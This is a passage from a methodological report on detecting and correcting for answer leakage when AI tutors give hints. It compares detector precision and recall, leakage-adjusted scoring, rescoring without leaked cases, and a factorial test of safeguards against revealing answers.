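An agreement score also doesn't show which way a detector errs. Precision (the share of flagged cases that are real leaks) and recall (the share of real leaks that the detector flags) are more informative. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models part of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often the weak models could finish the problem. They needed detectors because reasoning that already stated the answer would have spoiled the measurement. For mathematics, they wrote four text rules that look for the correct answer in a box, after "therefore",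 after "the answer is", or standing alone. For science questions and law-school logic puzzles, a small model judged whether a sentence settled on an option.

*Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) compared its detectors' results with learners' reports. Its 41 participants read 1,149 hints and reported when a hint gave away the answer.

| Detector | Checked against | Precision | Recall | F1 |
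|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules, mathematics (Roytburg and colleagues) | 100 labelled sentences | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Model judge, science (Roytburg and colleagues) | 37 labelled sentences | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Model judge, logic (Roytburg and colleagues) | 68 labelled sentences | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Exact match (*Chain-of-Hints*) | Learners' reports | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Model judge (*Chain-of-Hints*) | Learners' reports | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

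F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last two values follow from the published precision and recall. The science judge's figures are uncertain because only 7 of the 37 sentences contained a settled answer, and the judge found 6 of those 7.

With these figures, a tester can correct a raw count:

actual leaks ≈ flagged cases × precision / recall

If the mathematics rules flag 100 cases, there are probably about 124 leaks. If the exact-match rule flags 100 hints, there are about 1,100 leaks, so its raw count is nearly useless. These estimates assume that the new replies resemble those in the validation set, and they will be wrong if leaks are much rarer than they were there or take a different form.

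The detectors do so much worse against learners because learners notice clues that don't contain the answer. When asked which atom the Bohr model works for, learners considered "It is the first element on the periodic table" a giveaway, even though it doesn't include the word "hydrogen". The model judge made the opposite mistake on a question about the most abundant metal in the earth's crust, counting a hint about bauxite as a leak when the learner did not. Anyone who knows that bauxite is aluminium ore would agree with the judge, so whether a hint leaks can depend on what the student already knows.

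It is better to count direct leaks and steering separately. The judge in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) can detect direct leaks. It flags a hint only if the hint states the correct answer or a mathematically equivalent value, and it allows partial set-ups. *HintEval* (2025), a toolkit for evaluating hints, scores answer leakage separately from how far a hint narrows the possible answers.

Using several judges shows how much they disagree, which a single leak rate doesn't. In Kadir's first experiment, at least one of the three models found a leak in 392 of the ungated drafts, more than twice the number in which at least two did. The strictest gate reduced the leak rate by 33 percentage points according to one judge, 19 according to another and 14 according to the third. All three came from the same company, so judges from different companies might disagree even more. Human raters should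 have the answer key, which the reviewers for EducationQ apparently lacked, and shouldn't know which version of the system produced a reply.

### Giving the hint to a weak reader

Steering is easier to detect by its effect. In the hint-only test, a weak model receives the question, the options and one hint from the teacher, without the rest of the dialogue, and picks an option. A second run leaves out the hint for comparison. The model has to be weak because one that already answers nearly everything correctly has no room to improve.

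Suppose each run has 200 questions, and the reader picks the key 30 per cent of the time without hints and 45 per cent of the time with them. The difference is 15 points, and its standard error is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 200 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) ≈ 0.048

The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 9 points, either way, so the hints raised the score by between 6 and 24 points. Halving that interval would take four times as many questions. Using the same 200 questions in both runs usually narrows it too, because question difficulty then can't differ between runs, but only if the calculation compares the results question by question.

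The choice of reader probably affects the size of the rise more than the ranking of the teachers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated parts of their study with stronger readers, including one with 70 billion parameters, and the rankings of the twelve reasoning models correlated with those from their weak reader at 0.74 to 0.93.

A rise in correct answers does not prove that the hints leaked, because a good hint should also help the reader choose correctly. "It ends up 4 per cent cheaper" would help with the coat question by giving away the answer, but the advice to choose a starting price and work out the two changes in order would help too.

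Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, faced this problem when they evaluated the explanations that models give for their answers. Their reader tries to predict a model's answer from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. If it succeeds with the explanation alone, they class the explanation as leaking. For a tutor, let *d* be 1 if the hint turns the reader's wrong choice into the key, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if it makes no difference. The adjusted score is then

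½ × (average *d* for leaking hints + average *d* for other hints)

Suppose that 60 of the 200 hints in the example leak and account for 21 of the 30 extra correct answers, while the other 140 account for 9. The average gains are 35 points for the leaking hints and 6.4 for the others, so the adjusted score is 20.7. That is higher than the unadjusted 15 because the formula gives the small leaking group half the weight. Equal weighting suits Hase and colleagues, who don't regard a leak as a fault in an explanation and only want to stop the larger group from dominating the score. Someone testing a barrier should report the two averages separately, since the 6.4 points are the better estimate here of how much hints help without leaking the answer.

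The sorting into groups is also rough. A reader that sees only a hint and four options will guess right a quarter of the time, so about a quarter of harmless hints would be wrongly counted as leaking. Repeating the test with the options in different orders, and requiring the same choice each time, would reduce this error. Good explanations also tend to point to their conclusions. By Hase and colleagues' measure, human-written explanations leaked about 85 per cent of the time in one dataset and 97 per cent in another.

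A score that groups explanations by whether they leak is undefined if every explanation leaks, because one group is empty. Later measures try to avoid the grouping. *REV* (2022) compares an explanation with a bare restatement of the question and answer, and scores only what the explanation adds. In *RORA* (2024), Jiang, Lu and colleagues train a small model to predict the answer from the explanation alone and identify the words it relies on. Another model rewrites those words to suit other answers, and the model that reads the explanations is then trained to ignore whatever changes between versions. The researchers tested the measures on true-or-false questions, using explanations with and without deliberate leaks.

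| Explanation | No correction | Hase and colleagues | *REV* | *RORA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts, selected by people | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| The same facts plus the answer | 0.673 | undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Answer only | 0.673 | undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within a column matters. *RORA* is the only measure that ranks both explanations with real facts above both without them, and adding the answer to the facts hardly changes its score. But RORA identifies telltale words by averaging over a whole dataset, which works well when the leak is always "true" or "false". The telltale part of a steer usually depends on one question's options, as in "did the shop take off more than it added?", so RORA would probably miss more steers.

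A tutoring study can add two simpler checks. It can test the student on a fresh variant of the question, as Macina and colleagues did, and it can examine cases where the teacher was wrong. If students follow the teacher to wrong answers as readily as to right ones, they are following rather than reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues made a similar check by giving weak models reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer. If the weak models had mainly been copying, the reasoning models that helped them most when right should have misled them most when wrong. Instead, ranking the reasoning models by the weak models' accuracy gave fairly similar orders in both cases, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.81, although that accuracy fell by 33 points on average when the reasoning was wrong.

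### Scoring again without the leaks

Once a detector has marked the cases with leaks, the tester can remove them, recalculate the results and see whether the conclusions change. Roytburg and colleagues did this by discarding every test in which the weak model had seen a stated answer. The new ranking of the reasoning models correlated with the old one at 0.81 overall, but only at 0.61 on GPQA, where six of the twelve models moved by three places or more.

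GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, was still one of the least useful to weaker readers, but Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth in mathematics, from second to ninth in science and from first to fourth in logic. Much of its apparent helpfulness evidently came from stating the answer before the end of its reasoning. An average correlation of 0.81 would not have shown this drop, so a tester should also check individual teachers, especially the top-ranked one.

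Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback*, rescored an experiment with 321 Japanese high-school students. GPT-5 had written feedback in advance, in six styles, for each of the 37 answer options in seven biology questions, without stating the correct answer. The researchers read all 222 texts and found 29 that indirectly suggested the correct answer. Eighteen of the 29 were in the two styles that gave concrete revision steps or covered every element of the reasoning, which leave fewer answers open because they are more detailed.

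With all the texts included, students who got a question wrong did best on their next try after the standard feedback, and all five other styles were significantly worse. After the researchers removed the texts that leaked answers, the standard style still came first, at 64 per cent, but two of the five differences were no longer significant. One was for the style that covered every element. Its estimated difference barely changed, so the smaller sample probably explains the lost significance. The other was for the style that highlighted keywords, and its estimated difference halved.

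The keyword style also shows a weakness of this method. Its accuracy rose from 53 to 58 per cent when the leaking texts were removed, although removing leaks should lower a score if anything. Only two of its texts leaked, but they accounted for 51 of the 204 responses. The published totals imply that only about 37 per cent of the students who read those two texts chose correctly on their next try, compared with about 70 per cent for the leaking texts in the standard style. Either many students missed the clue or those questions were unusually hard. Leaks were particularly common in matching questions, so removing them also changed the mix of questions.

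A tester can avoid this by removing a question from every condition if it leaks in one, though this discards more data. The tester can also set bounds. If a teacher corrected 100 answers and 20 of those dialogues leaked, it would have corrected between 80 and 100 without the leaks, because some or all of the 20 students might have succeeded anyway. If two teachers' ranges don't overlap, the leaks can't have decided which was better. But leaks that the detector missed still affect the rescored result, so rescoring can't be more reliable than the detector.

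### Testing the two safeguards separately

These tests can show that a system leaks, but not which safeguard is preventing the leaks that don't happen. For that, the designer needs the four-way comparison that EducationQ lacks, with the options shown or withheld and the instruction present or absent. The key stays hidden throughout, and every condition starts from the same pre-test attempts and marks. To remove the instruction, the designer should delete only the words about not revealing answers and leave the request for thought-provoking questions, or the teaching style will change as well. The leak rates might look like this (the figures are invented):

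| | Instruction present | Instruction absent |
|---|---|---|
| Options withheld | 8% | 25% |
| Options shown | 10% | 40% |

Comparing across a row gives the effect of the instruction, which prevents 30 leaks per hundred dialogues when the teacher can see the options and 17 when it can't. Comparing down a column gives the effect of withholding the options, which prevents 15 without the instruction but only 2 with it. The gap between 15 and 2 is the interaction, so the two safeguards mostly stop the same leaks. A designer who already uses the instruction would care most about the 2, because that is how many more leaks withholding would prevent.

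Such a small difference is hard to measure. With 200 dialogues per condition, the 95 per cent interval around it would extend almost 6 points either way. Using all 1,498 of EducationQ's questions would only narrow that to about 2 points, and would take nearly 6,000 dialogues for each teacher.

The detector could also bias the comparison. A teacher that can see the options will often leak by naming a letter, which a simple rule can catch, while a teacher that can't see them has to leak by describing the answer. If the detector misses more of the descriptions, withholding the options will seem more effective than it is. People should check a sample of replies from every condition, including replies the detector didn't flag, and the tester should correct each condition's leak rate separately.

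The experiment also needs the two retry-only controls described earlier, one with a neutral message and one that reveals the correctness mark. Subtracting the first control's learning gain from each condition's gain shows how much the teacher contributed beyond the extra attempts. Subtracting the second control's gain instead shows how much the teacher contributed beyond the attempts and the mark together.

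If the student's gain falls when the teacher doesn't see the options, the student may have lost leaked answers or useful help, and the gain alone isn't enough to tell which. A post-test on fresh variants of the questions can help. If scores fall on the original questions but hold steady on the variants, the student mostly lost leaked answers. If both fall, withholding the options probably made the teaching worse.
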